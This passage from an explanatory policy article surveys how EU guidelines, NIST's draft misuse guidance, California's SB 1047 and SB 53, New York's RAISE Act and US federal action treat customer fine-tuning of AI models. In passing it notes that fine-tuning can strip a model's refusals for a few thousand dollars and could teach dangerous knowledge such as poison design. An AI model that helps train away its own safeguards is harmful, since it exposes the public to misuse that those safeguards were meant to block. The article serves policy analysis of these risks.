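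The code also uses the marginal-risk argument in one place. A developer doesn't have to follow the code's rules on protecting a model from theft if people can already download a more capable one. The rule on safeguards has no equally simple exemption, so a developer can't justify an unprotected tuning service just by pointing to a stronger open-weight model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If it suspected that a company had opened fine-tuning for a dangerous model without assessing the risk, it could ask for the evidence and test the model itself.

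The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has otherwise preferred to talk to companies first and use its formal powers when that isn't enough, as CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* explains.

These powers will come too late for most of the fine-tuning OpenAI has sold. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025. These include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, all of which OpenAI will have shut down by mid-January 2027. The Commission counts all of a provider's releases from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a 2026 release built on an older run could also have until 2027.

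The guidelines are also not binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The court could decide that a much smaller fine-tuning job had changed a model's risk "significantly". According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines leave this to case-by-case assessment, with the one-third threshold as a general presumption. The uncertainty poses little risk to an insurer, but the toxicology lab might want legal advice.

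### NIST's draft guidance on misuse

In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the first draft of AI 800-1, its voluntary guidance on preventing misuse of AI models. The draft covered models with at least tens of billions of weights that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks or "could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance. NIST took this definition from a 2023 executive order by President Biden.

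Under that wording, the guidance could cover a model that was harmless when released, because of what fine-tuning would bring out. A compute threshold can't take this into account. But developers may not know whether the definition covers them. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a comment on the draft by Schuett, Williams and colleagues, estimated that developers had publicly released at least 180 models large enough to meet the definition, but said it was unclear which were dangerous enough. It suggested that NIST name some clear cases, such as any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

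Schuett and colleagues at the research centre GovAI also wanted developers to do more to manage the risks from people who build on their models. They thought those people should consider following parts of the guidance themselves.

The Center for Democracy and Technology and the research institute Data & Society complained that the draft gave developers too little detail on how to warn customers that adapting a model may make its safeguards fragile. Adapting a model may also make earlier test results irrelevant. For example, a tendency to flatter users might be a sign that a general chatbot could manipulate people, but it matters little in an app that sets reminders.

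A warning like this would take almost no effort and would help the insurer more than most of the laws described here, because the insurer would probably test for the problem if it knew about it.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the same month NIST published a second draft of its guidance. The guidance would be voluntary, so a developer could ignore it without penalty.

### California and New York

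California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, is the closest American lawmakers have come to regulating fine-tuning directly. California's later SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal mainly with transparency.

| Bill or law | Status | Models covered | Treatment of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | A tuned version counts as a new covered model from 3 × 10^25 operations, if the tuning costs over $10 million |
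| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Over 10^26 operations | The developer's later fine-tuning counts towards the total |
| RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, in force from January 2027 | Over 10^26 operations | No separate threshold for tuned models |

SB 1047's compute threshold for fine-tuned models was about nine times the EU's fallback figure of 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A customer fine-tuning a model with a trillion weights would have had to train it on five trillion tokens to reach SB 1047's threshold.

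The bill would have had more effect below that threshold, where it treated tuned versions as derivatives of the original model. It would have required the original developer to take reasonable care to prevent them from causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties. A company selling self-serve tuning would therefore have been responsible for the models its customers made. It could have screened, tested and monitored them, but it might well have decided that offering fine-tuning of its best model wasn't worth the legal risk.

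Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Fine-tuning is one of the main ways to make such models, so his objection applies to compute thresholds in general.

SB 53 is much milder. Developers of frontier models must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a modification is substantial. A company can therefore largely decide for itself whether a fine-tuned version needs its own report.

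SB 53 counts making a model available for "modification" as deployment, so offering a fine-tuning service clearly qualifies. But it doesn't clearly require a new report when a developer opens fine-tuning for a model it has already released. An ordinary customer has no duties under SB 53, because the law covers only developers that have themselves used, or plan to use, more than 10^26 operations.

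The RAISE Act was stronger when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. That version required large developers to test whether someone could modify a model in a way that raised the risk of critical harm, and barred them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. A direct duty to consider modification before release would have suited fine-tuning well, without needing a second compute threshold.

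### Federal action

The executive order of June 2026 sets up voluntary pre-release reviews and does not regulate who may sell fine-tuning. A developer can decline a review and still open a tuning service. As of early December 2026, Congress was considering several bills on frontier AI but had passed none.

If Congress creates an approval process for powerful models, it will have to decide whether approval to let customers prompt a model also covers letting them fine-tune it. If one approval covers both, customers could train away the refusals that regulators had relied on. Requiring developers to return for a second review before they offer fine-tuning would close this gap in oversight.

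The government can also act without a specific rule, as it did in June 2026 when it limited who could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It could presumably put similar pressure on a fine-tuning service that worried it.

### Small jobs that change the risk

The strongest objection to compute thresholds is that removing a model's refusals takes very little compute. The House Homeland Security Committee estimated the cost of doing so for Z.AI's latest model at a few thousand dollars. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed, $3,000 buys about 2 × 10^21 operations. The EU's fallback threshold for a model with systemic risk is about 1,500 times that number.

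Teaching a model dangerous knowledge may not take much compute either. The toxicology lab's job uses less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold, but it could make the model better at designing poisons. A company that used a thousand times as much compute to teach the model to write legal briefs would add hardly any danger. Compute is a reasonable guide to how much a model has learned, but not to what it learned or which habits it lost.

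Thresholds are practical because a company can calculate its compute before it starts training, without running safety tests, and thousands of small customers can quickly confirm that the rules don't apply to them. The Commission also argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the systemic risk, which implies that it should be able to foresee the effects of smaller modifications. That expectation is fair for a provider that hosts its model, but much less fair for one that publishes the weights.

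Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, set out three alternatives:

- Governments could place duties on some of the companies that modify models, such as testing for new dangerous abilities or reporting incidents.
- They could require the original developers to reduce the risks of modification, for example by adding safeguards or limiting which changes customers can make.
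- They could pass no new rules, and instead publish voluntary guidance or clarify how existing liability law applies.

Duties on modifiers would put responsibility on the people who know what they trained the model to do. But modifiers range from individuals to large corporations worldwide, many know too little about the original model to test it properly, and criminals would ignore the rules. Duties on original developers affect far fewer companies, most of which can afford the work. But these companies can't predict every modification and may restrict access too much in response.

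Williams and colleagues recommend that governments start with voluntary guidance and include the risks of modification in any rules for original developers. They say governments should then watch how people modify models, and be ready to place targeted duties on modifiers that can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

This order makes sense for hosted fine-tuning. The host already has the tuned model on its servers, so requiring it to test the model is more realistic than asking an insurer to. For open-weight models, duties on the original developers can achieve less after release, and governments may need rules for some of the people who modify the models. A biology start-up that trains a model on dangerous subjects and then publishes the weights would be a better target than every company whose training exceeds some number of operations. A rule aimed at such start-ups would need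 a clear list of subjects, and it would still miss people who hide what they are doing.

### Whether developers may sell fine-tuning, and whether they must

None of these rules forbids developers from offering fine-tuning of their most capable models. The EU's code comes closest, because a signatory must not go ahead if it finds the systemic risk unacceptable. A company that could not protect a tuned model well enough would have to restrict or withhold the service, while one with better monitoring could sell the same service for an equally capable model.

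None of these rules requires a developer to offer fine-tuning either. The closest is an EU exemption for open-source models, which lets providers skip some of the documentation if they publish the weights under a licence that allows anyone to use, modify and share the model. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so it gives no developer a reason to release its strongest model openly.

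The rules therefore give developers a slight incentive to be cautious about fine-tuning. A developer that offers it must carry out extra assessments and may be fined for doing them badly, but refusing every customer breaks none of these rules.
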